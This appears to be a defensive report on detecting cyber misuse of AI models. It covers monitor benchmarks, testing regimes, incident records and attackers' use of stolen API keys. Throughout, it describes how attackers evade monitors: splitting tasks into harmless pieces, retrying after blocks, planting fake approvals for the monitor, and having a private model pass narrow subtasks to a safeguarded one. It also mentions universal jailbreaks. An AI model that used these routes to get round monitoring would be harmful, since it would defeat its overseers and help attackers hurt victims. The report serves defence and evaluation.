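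The timing results are much weaker. A developer has to set its threshold before the attacks arrive, so the last column is the better guide to performance in deployment. In that column, the monitor that read one message at a time did better than the one that judged the latest action using the whole conversation as context.

But almost all the badly timed flags were early. With thresholds set beforehand, flags came late in at most 3% of attacks. Of the 21 early flags the researchers examined, 18 concerned preparation, such as drafting a phishing message or searching for a target's credentials. Two concerned steps that were already harmful, so the label was wrong, and only one was groundless. Many of the early flags from the monitor that judged overall purpose were on the user's request just before the agent committed to the harmful action. When the researchers counted only that monitor's scores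 for the agent's messages, its best timing result rose from 17% to 41%.

The low timing scores therefore show that these monitors often raise a flag before the agent has done anything the researchers consider harmful. They are not evidence that the monitors react too slowly. Whether flagging early is a fault depends on how the flag is used. An early flag is a good reason to watch an account more closely, but a weaker reason to ban its owner.

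#### Flags on requests the agent refused

In the traces that end in a refusal, the agent carries out the user's requests until it detects the danger and stops. Sometimes it stops just as it would have taken its first harmful action. Pramod and colleagues count any flag on a trace that ends in a refusal as a false positive, because the agent never does anything harmful.

The Gemma monitor that judged the agent's latest action flagged 47% of these traces, and the one that read only the current message flagged 28%. Both had flagged at most 10% of ordinary harmless traces at the same thresholds. The monitor that judged the conversation's overall purpose flagged 95%. It gave the refusals themselves an average score of 9.3 out of 10, apparently because it treated an agent's statement that a task looked like fraud as confirmation that it was.

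Many of these flags would be correct for a developer looking for malicious users. Someone who asks for help with an intrusion and is refused has still tried to misuse the model, and may rephrase the request and try again. But the developer needs a monitor that distinguishes attempts from successes, because a reviewer should deal with an agent that is sending out stolen data before one that has refused to.

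The prompt-injection traces show a related problem for innocent users. In the harmless traces, the agent reads a hostile instruction and ignores it. The Gemma monitor that judged the conversation's overall purpose had an AUC of 0.52, barely better than guessing. At any threshold that flagged attacks, it also flagged at least 63% of the harmless traces. The monitor that judged the agent's actions had an AUC of 0.985. A malware analyst's agent reads hostile text all day, so a monitor that adds up such text across requests would make this error worse.

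#### Limits of the benchmark

A 10% false-positive rate is far too high for production, since a developer with 10 million sessions a day would wrongly flag about a million of them. Recall at a tolerable false-positive rate could be much lower, and for some monitors it can't be measured with these scores. Pramod and colleagues tried a 2% limit in six tests of their three main Gemma monitors, three on decomposition and three on prompt injection. In five of the six, no threshold met the limit, because so many harmless traces had received the highest scores that even the strictest threshold flagged more than 2% of them.

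The decomposition traces are also artificial. Gemma wrote all the agent's messages and made up the results of its commands, so no tool ran. It also had access to the attacker's goal while writing, and sometimes had the agent act on the goal before the user had asked for it. This might make attacks easier to recognise, although withholding the goal from Gemma in a test on 50 traces barely changed one monitor's results. Using the same model as writer and monitor seems to matter less, because nine other models gave broadly similar results.

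Another model, Claude Opus 5, labelled the message where each harm window opened in the decomposition traces. A model from OpenAI labelled 40 of the same traces and chose the same message in 27. Unlike the AUC, the timing scores depend directly on these labels. The attacks include harms other than cyber misuse, and the researchers don't report cyber results separately.

The most important limitation for cross-request monitoring is that each trace is a single conversation. The monitor receives all the relevant messages in order and never has to work out which sessions or accounts belong together. A recall of 94% under these conditions is weak evidence that the monitor would catch an attacker who uses a new session for each step, and no evidence that it would catch one who uses several accounts.

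### Flagging an attack in time to stop it

A correct flag still helps an investigation even if it comes after data has left the victim's network. The developer can ban the accounts and warn the victim, who can change stolen passwords and close the attacker's way in, but these steps do not get the data back. In the GTG-1002 campaign, Anthropic's monitoring detected the operation after some of the intrusions had succeeded.

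Recall doesn't show whether a monitor flags attacks early enough to stop them. Suppose a monitor flags 90 of 100 attacks, but only 40 of them before any data is stolen. Its recall is 90%, but it can prevent at most 40 of the thefts. Isak and Dressman report whether their monitor flagged each attack, but not at what stage, so their 75% figure doesn't show how many attacks it could have prevented.

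Cross-request monitors need several pieces of evidence to detect a pattern, which can delay detection. A developer could lower the threshold and flag users who have two of the three parts of a phishing attack. This would leave more time to act, but would also flag many web developers who have a login form and an email template.

The time between a flag and the developer's response matters too. Pramod and colleagues measure timing in messages, not minutes. If an agent produced one message per second, a window of 10 messages would close in ten seconds, before a person could read the flag. Periodic scans of stored activity would usually come too late as well. To stop an attack at this speed, the monitor must run alongside the agent and be able to pause it automatically.

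An automatic pause affects innocent users whenever the monitor is wrong, so the developer needs a response it can easily reverse. For computer use, Anthropic developed the option to disable the tool for accounts that show signs of misuse. The user isn't banned but can no longer use the tool to act on other systems, which gives a reviewer time to examine the evidence.

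## How misuse escapes detection and how to test for it

Monitors can also miss misuse in traffic that they read. Each method of detection depends on assumptions about how attackers behave, and an attacker who breaks one of them may escape notice. Five of these assumptions are:

- The user's stated purpose is true.
- The harm shows in one place.
- The account holder is the person using the account.
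- The monitor can read the content, and the developer notices repeated attempts.
- The misuse stays on the developer's platform.

### False claims about purpose

Attackers may claim to be doing authorised testing, as the GTG-1002 group did. A monitor that accepts such claims will clear attackers, but disregarding the claims will lead it to flag real testers.

Some attackers may have a real record of legitimate work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an attacker who claimed to have received rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies. The attacker had also broken into both companies and extorted them. If the claim was true, the attacker could have shown a reviewer real evidence of legitimate security research.

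Attackers can also aim false claims at the monitor itself. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) had people test a monitor for two months. Some testers planted fake approvals in the text it read, and the monitor caught 528 of the 644 sessions in which they did so (82%). The testers could see the monitor's scores, so attackers who can't see them might succeed less often.

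If someone claims to be testing their employer's network but sends commands to a dozen unrelated organisations, the commands are better evidence of what they are doing than the claim. The developer can also verify users before allowing riskier work, but this shuts out legitimate testers who can't or won't complete the checks. Astra completed 7.4% of OpenAI's cyber red-teaming tasks under standard safeguards and 76.9% with Daybreak Blue access.

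### Harm divided into pieces

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, June 2025) examined how much a safeguarded model can help an attacker who already has a weaker model without safeguards, and showed how often decomposition escapes a cross-conversation monitor.

To test whether splitting a question into harmless-looking parts could get past a model's safeguards, researchers needed questions that a weaker model couldn't answer alone and the safeguarded model, GPT-5, would refuse. They generated 4,800 candidates and kept 50 on biology, along with some on cybersecurity. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the biology questions correctly when asked directly, mainly because it refused. When the weaker model split up each question and combined GPT-5's answers, the success rate was between 45% and 51%, compared with 19% for the best jailbreak.

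Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues then tested whether monitors could tell these attacks from similar but permitted questions. The table gives each monitor's AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| What the monitor judged | Monitor | AUC for decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt | Llama Guard, a small safety classifier | 0.60 |
| One prompt | The same classifier, trained on these attacks | 0.76 |
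| A user's most suspicious prompts together | The trained classifier | 0.79 |
| A user's most suspicious prompts together | Llama 3 70B, a larger general model | 0.86 |

The cross-conversation monitor selected up to 30 of the most suspicious prompts from each user's history of 10 to 400 and judged them together. This helped the larger model most, improving on its earlier AUC of 0.71. But when attackers mixed in many harmless requests, every monitor produced far more false positives at a given recall. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues concluded that decomposition could still often get past such monitors.

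The harmless prompts also concerned hazardous subjects, which made the test harder, but the monitor knew which prompts came from the same user, which made it easier. The user histories were random samples of prompts rather than records of real people at work. For these reasons, the AUC figures don't estimate how well a production monitor would detect cyberattacks, though the result is good evidence that decomposition weakens detection.

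#### Later monitors

The monitor that Brown, Bhargav and colleagues published in May 2026 works without information about which accounts belong together. It first gives each request a suspicion score. It then converts the text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and places the request in a cluster with similar requests from any account. When a request is fairly suspicious, or its cluster has collected enough suspicious material, a language model reviews the related conversations together and decides whether to block the request.

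The researchers hid 50 simulated attacks in harmless traffic and counted an attack as caught if the monitor blocked at least one harmful request.

| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.7% |
| 10 | Clusters across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.5% |
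| 100 | Clusters across accounts | 65.8% | 1.5% |

The new monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier and added almost no delay to about 99% of traffic. But its advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows, and real attackers are probably much rarer than one conversation in a hundred. Blocking 1.5% of harmless conversations would also be far too much for a large service.

*TwinGate* (2026) proposes another monitor for traffic that the developer can't trace to individual users, and reports that the monitor substantially outperforms earlier defences. But Sun and colleagues tested adapted versions of this monitor and the clustering monitor, and neither stopped more than a negligible share of attacks.

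Sun and colleagues used 91 synthetic cyber programming tasks, which together required 365 pieces of code. They also collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces. Each monitor was allowed to block at most 1% of those requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. With the best monitor that stayed within both limits, 97.6% of attacks succeeded at the first attempt.

The two sets of results probably differ because the studies used different harmless traffic. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues used general coding and web tasks, which look less like attacks than harmless requests for the same code do. In Sun and colleagues' tests, five of eight scoring methods separated requests for attack-related code from unrelated traffic with AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99. None reliably distinguished people who were also collecting the other pieces of an attack from people who were not. A clustering monitor may therefore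 find people who request parts of an attack without showing which of them are assembling one.

#### The cost of distrusting new accounts

When an attacker spreads work across new accounts, the newness of the accounts is itself a signal. Sun and colleagues calculated how useful this signal would be to an ideal monitor that knows which piece of the work each request supplies. If legitimate requests for each piece came from a stable, recognisable group of users, the monitor would have to block 0.8% of those requests to stop every attack that made only one attempt. If legitimate users also arrived through new accounts, it would have to block 17.5%.

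A developer can make new accounts harder to misuse by requiring identity checks, payment or a waiting period before risky work. These measures also make legitimate new users spend money, wait or give up privacy. They would do little against someone with a supply of established accounts.

Attackers may also split their work across AI services from different companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) notes that they may use different models at different stages. Each company then has records of only the work done on its own service. Companies can share what they learn about attackers, as Anthropic did in some of its cases, but a mistaken report could lead several companies to restrict an innocent user.

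### Someone else's account

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a hacktivist who used stolen API keys and a criminal who used one stolen key for about three weeks. A thief's requests are logged as the customer's own and mixed with legitimate ones. They may also benefit from the customer's clean history, looser limits or exemption from data retention. Linking requests by account helps detect harmful tasks split into harmless-looking requests, but it can make a thief harder to detect.

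A fraudulent account has no honest customer behind it to notice the activity or complain. Even an honest reseller may pass on requests from customers the developer can't identify, one of whom may be planning an intrusion.

The remaining sign of a stolen key is a change in the account's behaviour. An account that normally summarises invoices might begin scanning networks at night from another country. But a company that has just hired a security team could produce a similar change. Disabling the key immediately may also shut down the customer's own product. The developer can cause less disruption by blocking the unusual activity and asking the customer, through a separate channel, whether it is theirs.

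Companies can limit the damage in advance by restricting where a key works and replacing keys regularly. This takes extra administration, and automated jobs may break when staff forget to update a key. A developer can require resellers to give each end user a separate identifier, which lets the monitor link that user's requests but makes the user less anonymous.

### Disguised content and repeated attempts

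A monitor may detect a plain request but miss the same request in disguise, as the Google DeepMind probe often did with attacks rewritten as stories. Developers can train monitors on disguised examples or use a second model to interpret what a request likely means. Training mainly helps with disguises that somebody has already thought of. Using a second model costs more, and it may misinterpret unusual but innocent writing.

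The disguise doesn't have to work every time. Suppose an attack needs four pieces and the monitor blocks 80% of attempts to get each one. With one attempt per piece, the attacker gets all four only 0.16% of the time. If attempts are independent, the chance of getting one piece within *R* attempts is:

chance of success = 1 − (chance of a block)^*R*

With ten attempts per piece, the chance is about 89% for each piece and 63% for all four. A monitor that does well in a test of single attempts can therefore be weak against someone who keeps trying.

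Retries also undo much of the benefit of distrusting new accounts. In the favourable case above, where legitimate users were easy to recognise, Sun and colleagues calculated that attacks would succeed 37% of the time with two attempts per piece and 92% with sixteen. In another simulation, an attacker whose only feedback was whether each request passed succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one who never adapted. A block provides less information to the monitor than to the attacker, because it doesn't show whether the user was an attacker.

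Failed attempts are useful evidence if the developer can link them to one another. In the four-piece example, an attacker allowed ten attempts at each piece would trigger about 14 blocks on average. Testers of Brown, Bhargav and colleagues' monitor reused variations of their attacks even after changing user IDs, and the monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions. More text within the same conversation improved detection only up to a point.

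A developer can respond to repeated blocks by slowing the account down, reviewing it or narrowing what the model will do, as OpenAI can with Astra. But legitimate security workers also rephrase requests after a mistaken block, and if that triggers more blocks, the developer may treat the system's errors as evidence against them. Reviewers therefore need to check whether the original block was correct before counting it against the user.

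### Work done outside the platform

A refusal or ban may move misuse elsewhere without ending it. OpenAI banned a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had sought help planning a covert influence operation against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, which suggested that the operation had gone ahead without its help. The reports also described operators running AI models on their own machines. Although this case was not a cyberattack, hackers can also switch to models they run themselves.

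Attackers can also combine a private model with a monitored one. In Brown, Bhargav and colleagues' tests, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, working alone, solved none of a set of difficult security exercises. When gpt-oss-120b planned the work and gave narrow tasks to the stronger GPT-5.2, the pair solved between 37% and 40%. GPT-5.2 never received the full goal, so a monitor reading only its conversations couldn't see that goal.

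The developer may still see the individual tasks, and a victim or another company may supply the missing context. In the Japanese case, OpenAI's investigators found public online activity consistent with some of the tactics in the reports. A developer without that context could also block more of the tasks, but many ordinary programmers need help with the same ones. An attack that runs entirely on open-weight models does not appear in a closed model's traffic.

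### Testing a monitor in production

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers no cyber misuse of Claude Fable or Mythos, the company's most capable models, because the company found none. Strong safeguards may have kept attackers away, or some misuse may have gone undetected. To tell these explanations apart, a developer has to run known misuse through its monitoring system and check whether it is detected.

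A *red-team test* looks for ways to defeat the safeguards, and testers might try hundreds of approaches to find one that works. In a *seeded test*, testers run authorised imitations of misuse through the production system to see whether the developer detects them. Seeded tests should include ordinary misuse as well as difficult cases, because the aim is to learn how the whole system responds.

#### Independent testers

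The people who build a monitor tend to share the assumptions behind it, so a developer also needs outside testers. In spring 2026, experts at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-5.5 and developed a universal jailbreak, a method that works on many forbidden requests without being redesigned. This took them six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including those in multi-turn agent tasks, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* also reports.

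That figure matters for a safety case based on attackers' effort. Six hours of work produced a method for the whole set of requests, so the average time per request was very short. But the result measures only how hard it was to defeat the safeguards. A developer needs a separate test to learn whether its investigators would notice and ban such an account.

Bug bounties bring in a wider range of testers by paying for successful attacks. Anthropic tested its classifiers for chemical, biological and nuclear misuse this way, but those results don't apply to cyber misuse. If the developer exempts participants from bans, the bounty also can't show whether bans would have stopped them.

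Automated attackers may also be able to do more than human effort suggests. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. For Astra, OpenAI used at least 200,000 GPU-hours on one part of its automated testing. Repeating only old attacks would have missed some weaknesses. Earlier cyber jailbreaks and systematic variations on them produced no successful exploits on OpenAI's benchmark, but a search for new methods found jailbreaks that obtained help with exploit development. OpenAI then added mitigations.

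The testers' access affects what such results mean. OpenAI's internal testers could often read the model's reasoning and the safeguard policies, which outsiders can't. If testers fail to break the system even with this access, that is stronger evidence that the safeguards work than if they had failed without it. If they succeed, the result doesn't show how long an outsider would need, so the developer should report the testers' access, skill and time alongside the outcome.

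#### Staff who don't know about the test

Reviewers may look more carefully than usual if they know that a test is running, so only a small group should know the details of a seeded test. That group should include someone who can stop the test and someone who can prevent a mistaken report to the police. The testers should use accounts that look ordinary, attack only systems prepared for the purpose, and use invented data. The developer should keep a sealed record of the test accounts so that it can later remove them from its misuse statistics.

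Seeded tests should cover every important route in the coverage inventory, because a test on the developer's own API wouldn't show whether a cloud company's staff respond to alerts about the same behaviour. To test detection of stolen credentials, the developer could ask a customer's management to authorise unusual activity on a special account without warning the customer's security team. This would test the alert, the customer's response and the communication between the customer and the developer.

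The test also needs authorised security workers to carry out similar tasks through comparable accounts, and reviewers should not know which accounts are theirs. Without this comparison, a developer could score perfectly by flagging everyone who does security work.

#### Whole campaigns

A test made of single requests can't show whether the developer connects related ones. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) describes a more realistic test with 26 attack scenarios, all of which cover at least two stages of an attack and 14 of which cover at least three. One set contains 109 attack messages among about 1,100 sessions, roughly 1,000 of which have no part in an attack. The monitor therefore has to connect the attack messages to each other, and the many unrelated sessions test whether it raises false alarms.

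Testers should record what happens at each stage, as in this invented campaign with 40 requests from four accounts:

| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Request-level monitor | Flagged 2 of 40 requests |
| Cross-request monitor | Linked 3 of 4 accounts after two hours |
| First human review | Nine hours after the alert |
| Enforcement | Banned 3 of 4 accounts |
| Simulated harm | Test data left the network after five hours |

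Counting this campaign as "detected" would be correct but would hide two failures. The review came six hours after the theft, and the attacker still had an account. The table also shows that the nine-hour wait needs to be shortened, which a better classifier wouldn't do. A few such campaigns can expose weaknesses like these but are too few to establish a recall figure.

#### Adaptation and retesting

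Real attackers may keep trying after being blocked, so testers should be free to change their approach and open new accounts. The developer should set limits on attempts, time and money beforehand, then report how detection changes as testers approach those limits. OpenAI scores repeated attempts strictly in some of its jailbreak tests of Astra, where the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in every attempt.

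Six people tested Brown, Bhargav and colleagues' monitor over two months, making more than 100,000 attacks with 1,159 user IDs. They found that rewording could scatter one attack among several clusters and delay review, and that ambiguous examples stayed in the monitor's memory too long and caused false alarms. The researchers changed the monitor to compare related clusters and select evidence more carefully. Both changes also affect ordinary users, so testing them requires legitimate traffic as well as the old attacks.

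Developers need to repeat the tests whenever they change the model, the monitor, a threshold or the products through which people use the model. A new model needs a new probe and may make previously harmless help dangerous. A higher threshold may reduce false alarms but let an old attack through. The retest must use the configuration that customers receive. OpenAI updated its safeguards after AISI broke them on GPT-5.5, but a configuration problem in the deployed version prevented AISI from verifying whether the new safeguards worked. The six-hour jailbreak is therefore evidence only about the earlier safeguards.

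## Investigating flags and reading incident records

Seeded tests show how a monitoring system handles attacks that the developer planned. When the system flags a real user, investigators have to work out what the user was doing, who else took part and whether anyone was harmed. A few of their findings become public, which are the main evidence outsiders have of how monitoring performs against real attackers.

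### From flag to repair

Investigators first decide which flags to open, a step called triage. They prioritize attacks in progress because AI-assisted intrusions move quickly. In one case Anthropic published in September 2026, an attacker went from a stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

A blocked request may still need investigation. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked requests for help with a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily. Investigators looked further because the applicants planned to do the work at a military research institute. They found a platform that gave dozens of researchers covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it.

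Investigators also need to save evidence early. If a developer deletes unflagged text after 30 days and first flags a campaign on day 45, the prompts from the campaign's first two weeks are already gone.

The next step is to look for the attacker's other accounts. One person producing fake news in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts, but used a custom program that always requested the same batch of headlines, stories and image prompts. A habit this distinctive strongly links the accounts. In two Chinese surveillance cases, investigators found a shared exit point of a commercial VPN (a service that hides a user's location). This is a weaker link because many unrelated customers may use the same exit point.

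Investigators can correctly link an account to a group even if the account wasn't used for the group's misuse. Anthropic connected nine accounts to Russian freelancers who were developing attack drones, but eight of the nine were used only for ordinary freelance work. A count of linked accounts would therefore overstate how many the group had used for weapons.

Investigators judge intent by comparing what users claim with what they do. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who told Claude Code, in a file of standing instructions, that the work was security testing under official support contracts. The same person had Claude write ransom notes demanding $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin. Few cases contain evidence this clear, and careful attackers try not to leave such evidence.

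*Attribution* means identifying who is behind an operation. A developer doesn't need it to ban an account, but it helps investigators warn likely victims and recognise the attacker later. OpenAI (2025) linked a group of accounts to known hacking groups partly because someone had reportedly sent phishing messages from one account's email address. In OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), the evidence came from a Telegram channel for Russian-speaking criminals, where the users had posted about their activities. Technical skill is weaker evidence of who is responsible, because AI now lets a lone amateur run the kind of campaign that once required a state's resources.

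Investigators then have to choose when to act. Waiting may reveal more accounts and victims, but the attack continues in the meantime. If a thief is using a customer's key, banning the customer would punish the victim of the theft.

The person running the chikungunya platform regained access within days of being banned and was soon using consumer subscriptions under new identities. In Mali, a consultant had used Claude to design a national surveillance system that runs on local AI models, so the ban stopped his work with Claude but left the system running. Investigators therefore need to keep watching for attackers after a ban.

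Apart from any legal duty to report, the developer should warn everyone who can still limit the damage. This may include the customer whose key the attacker stole, the organisations attacked and those organisations' customers. In one case, a suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment, broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In a case like this, an AI developer may be able to identify only the software company, which then has to warn its customers.

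Finally, the developer updates its detectors. After the ransom case, Anthropic began building a classifier for that type of activity and added another detection method to its standard enforcement. After a criminal in another case sold ransomware written with Claude, it introduced new ways to detect users uploading, modifying or generating malware. A developer can also run an updated detector over stored traffic to find other attackers who used the same method and to see how many legitimate users it would flag.

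### What an incident record needs

A useful incident record gives four dates: the first known misuse, the first flag, the first human review and the ban. The gaps between them help show which part of the system was slow.

| Gap | What a long gap suggests |
|---|---|
| First misuse to first flag | The monitors missed the early activity or couldn't read it |
| First flag to first human review | The queue was too long, or triage ranked the flag too low |
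| First human review to ban | The evidence was unclear, or investigators chose to keep watching |

The record should also include what prompted the investigation, such as a monitor's flag or a tip from a customer, another company or a journalist. If it was a tip, investigators should check whether a monitor had already flagged the account and nobody had read the flag.

Another field lists the monitors that missed the activity, separating those that read the traffic from those that had no access to it. Anthropic reports part of this for an Iranian malware developer who used free accounts in 16 single-user organisations. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less consistently when the user split the work into smaller sessions.

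Under known harm, the record should separate confirmed damage from attackers' claims. Anthropic reports that attackers who targeted an energy company claimed they could control electric-car chargers in customers' homes. In a romance scam case from February 2026, the scammers' messages suggested they were earning thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI couldn't verify this.

The last field is for what remains unknown, such as whether the attacker had other accounts or used other companies' models. If the early prompts no longer exist, the investigators should describe the first date as "earliest known misuse".

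### Two cases from September 2026

Two cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report show how much a detailed account can leave out. The first involves a group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 and considers consistent with Russian state espionage. Its activity matches public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group widely attributed to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, including government ministries, embassies and drone manufacturers, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and redirected guests to its own servers, where it prepared malware for their devices. AI agents checked whether security products detected the group's malware and, if so, rewrote it until it went undetected.

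Anthropic explains these methods in detail, but doesn't say how it found the group or when the misuse began. The report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers spent several days studying a stolen drone vision system, and the range of tools and targets suggests that the whole operation lasted much longer.

Microsoft published its own account of the hotel Wi-Fi technique in July 2026. Anthropic mentions this account but doesn't say whether it prompted the investigation, drew on Anthropic's findings or was independent. The group had Claude run commands on victims' systems, collect credentials and move between machines, which is some of the most dangerous behaviour Anthropic's monitors are supposed to catch. The case is good evidence for the monitors if they detected this activity early, but if investigators learned of it only from Microsoft,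 the monitors missed it.

The second case involves suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, who stole customers' Claude API keys during several intrusions. They used one key for roughly three weeks. In that time, they broke into a French retail chain, probed an online identity service and continued an attack on a nonprofit. One affiliate also worked on a website for selling stolen payment-card data.

Anthropic doesn't say why the misuse of the key ended after three weeks. Anthropic may have disabled the key, the customer may have noticed the extra usage, or the attackers may have moved on. A monitor may also have flagged the key on the first day without anyone acting on it. Three weeks was long enough to do great damage, since another affiliate copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to over 40 organisations in about 34 hours.

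| Field | GTG-20006 | Stolen API key |
|---|---|---|
| First misuse | No date | No date, but use lasted roughly three weeks |
| First flag | No date | No date |
| First human review | No date | No date |
| Ban | Anthropic disrupted the operation, no date | Anthropic banned associated accounts, no date |
| Source of the lead | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Monitors that missed it | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
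| Known harm | Email taken from at least eight organisations; over 300,000 national identity records stolen | Retail chain compromised; attacks on other organisations |
| Main unknowns | Duration and Microsoft's role, if any | Who noticed the theft, and what ended it |

An auditor can learn a lot from these records about how the attackers worked, but can't calculate how long detection or review took in either case. A hacktivist who attacked European political organisations also used stolen keys, running a campaign entirely on them for a month and switching between them to blend in with the owners' traffic.

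### What other threat reports disclose

Elsewhere in the same report, Anthropic does say, at least in general terms, where its leads on all nine influence operations came from. Five came from its own investigations, two from internal detections and two from outside tips, one of them from OpenAI. None of the five main cyber case studies has a similar statement. Anthropic may have security reasons for the difference, but it doesn't give any.

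Its August 2025 report was more open about cybercrime and related fraud:

| Operation | What led Anthropic to it | What Anthropic says about timing |
|---|---|---|
| Extortion affecting at least 17 organisations | Investigators searching without a specific alert | The 17 were from a single month |
| Chinese attacks on Vietnamese infrastructure | Investigators searching without a specific alert | The campaign lasted nine months |
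| Russian-speaking malware developer | Clio, its system for grouping similar activity | Malware appeared on a public scanning site within two hours of Claude writing it |
| North Korean malware group | Automated checks on new accounts | Two of four accounts banned before sending a prompt |
| North Korean fraudulent job applicants | Public reporting, then intelligence from partners | No detection time |

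The first two cases suggest that Anthropic's routine monitors had not raised a sufficient alarm. The malware developer's case also shows how little time an AI developer may have to act, because investigators couldn't have recalled the malware even if they had banned the account the same day. The blocked North Korean accounts are a clearer success, although no one can know what the group would have done with Claude.

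OpenAI arranges its cases differently, usually describing the actor, the actor's behaviour and the impact, which helps readers judge whether an operation achieved anything. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two Chinese propaganda campaigns and concludes that they had little effect. But it omits the source of the lead and the dates of the first flag and the bans, so readers can't tell from it how quickly OpenAI detected the campaigns. The case studies in OpenAI's February 2026 report cover scams, influence operations and suspicious approaches to US officials, but no network intrusions.

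Google's published threat intelligence has helped other companies detect attackers. The North Korean group that Anthropic blocked used internet addresses and domains that Google and the security company Silent Push had already reported. Anthropic also cites a Google threat tracker on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers. However, lists of addresses and methods don't show how long an attacker used a model before its developer noticed.

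### What a published case proves

A well-documented case proves that a particular kind of misuse occurs. GTG-20006, for example, established that spies use commercial AI models inside victims' networks. The case also shows how the attackers divided the work between themselves and the model, which helps developers design better tests.

An incident record also proves that someone detected the misuse at least once. That may not have been the monitor, because investigators may have started from a tip or their own search. A case counts as evidence for a particular monitor only if the record shows that the monitor raised the flag that led to the investigation.

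The number of cases a developer publishes doesn't show how common misuse is, because a case appears only if investigators notice the operation, find enough evidence to confirm it and decide it is worth publishing. Careless attackers are probably overrepresented, since they are easier to notice and leave clearer evidence of intent. Anthropic says it chose its September cases for being notable and novel, and that they "aren't typical misuse", so fifty ordinary phishing operations may get less space than one unusual espionage campaign.

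A systematic search gives a better idea of frequency. In its biology work, Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. This shows how unrepresentative the five published biology cases are. But the search covered only activity that Anthropic could connect to those institutions, so it too could have missed people who hid their affiliation.

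### The rise from 33% to 56%

Guru and colleagues found that the share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% to 56% between the two halves of their study. They interpret the rise as a sign that attackers are using AI for more dangerous work, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed.

Better detection could produce the whole increase. Suppose that each half of the year has 400 lower-risk attackers and 400 higher-risk ones, and that only the detection of the higher-risk group improves:

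| | Lower-risk accounts caught | Higher-risk accounts caught | Higher-risk share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 200 of 400 (50%) | 100 of 400 (25%) | 33% |
| Second half | 200 of 400 (50%) | 256 of 400 (64%) | 56% |

The attackers in this example haven't changed at all. The general relationship is:

odds that a caught account is higher-risk = odds among all attackers × (higher-risk recall ÷ lower-risk recall)

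The rise from 33% to 56% multiplies the odds on the left by about 2.5. If the mix of attackers stayed the same, Anthropic's detection of higher-risk accounts must have improved about 2.5 times as much as its detection of lower-risk ones. A smaller difference in improvement would explain only part of the rise.

Anthropic did improve its detection around the time the second half of the study began. It had announced its work on a classifier for AI-run extortion shortly before, in August 2025. Its new malware detectors may have had the opposite effect, because many lower-risk attackers also write malware. Guru and colleagues don't report recall for either group, so nobody outside Anthropic can calculate the net effect.

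There is other evidence that attackers' behaviour changed. Observations of automated data theft rose by 6.2%, alongside the increase in account discovery. But a monitor that had become better at recognising attackers' activity inside networks would also find more of both. The median number of techniques per account stayed at 16, which is some evidence that investigators did not simply document the later accounts more thoroughly.

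The study included only accounts with enough detail to identify techniques, which may also have affected the result. If long, automated attacks left more detail than short conversations, and more of the accounts banned in the second half involved such attacks, the higher-risk share would have risen partly because of this selection.

A real increase is plausible, especially since tools for running automated attacks have become publicly available. But the two percentages don't measure its size or show that the number of dangerous attackers grew, because a share can rise while the total falls. Anthropic could test its interpretation by publishing the number of accounts in each half and repeating the comparison using only accounts that its March 2025 detectors would have caught.

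### No cyber misuse found on Fable or Mythos

Anthropic says the safeguards on its most capable models greatly limit harmful cyber work. These safeguards may explain why its September 2026 report has no cyber cases involving Fable or Mythos. But attackers may also have had little access to these models, or Anthropic may have failed to detect their misuse.

The biology cases provide some indirect support for blocking. Anthropic's classifiers confined a researcher studying dangerous forms of bird flu to its weakest models, and the chikungunya platform began sending another company's model requests that Claude would refuse. Attackers blocked on Fable could have done the same. But the cyber classifiers are separate, so these cases don't show how well those classifiers work.

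Limited access must explain part of the result. Only approved partners could use Mythos, and Fable became available in June 2026, so the report covers less than three months of its use. One criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model and failed each time. But the limits didn't keep out everyone who broke the rules, because one of the report's distillation cases involved a model of this class.

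Those three months were also a short time to find a careful attacker. The Chinese campaign against Vietnamese infrastructure lasted nine months. If a similar campaign began on Fable in June, Anthropic might not have found it by August.

How Anthropic counts cases could matter too. Because the system reroutes cyber requests from Fable to Opus 4.8, someone who tried to use Fable for an attack might appear in the records as a user of Opus. Anthropic doesn't explain how it classifies such cases.

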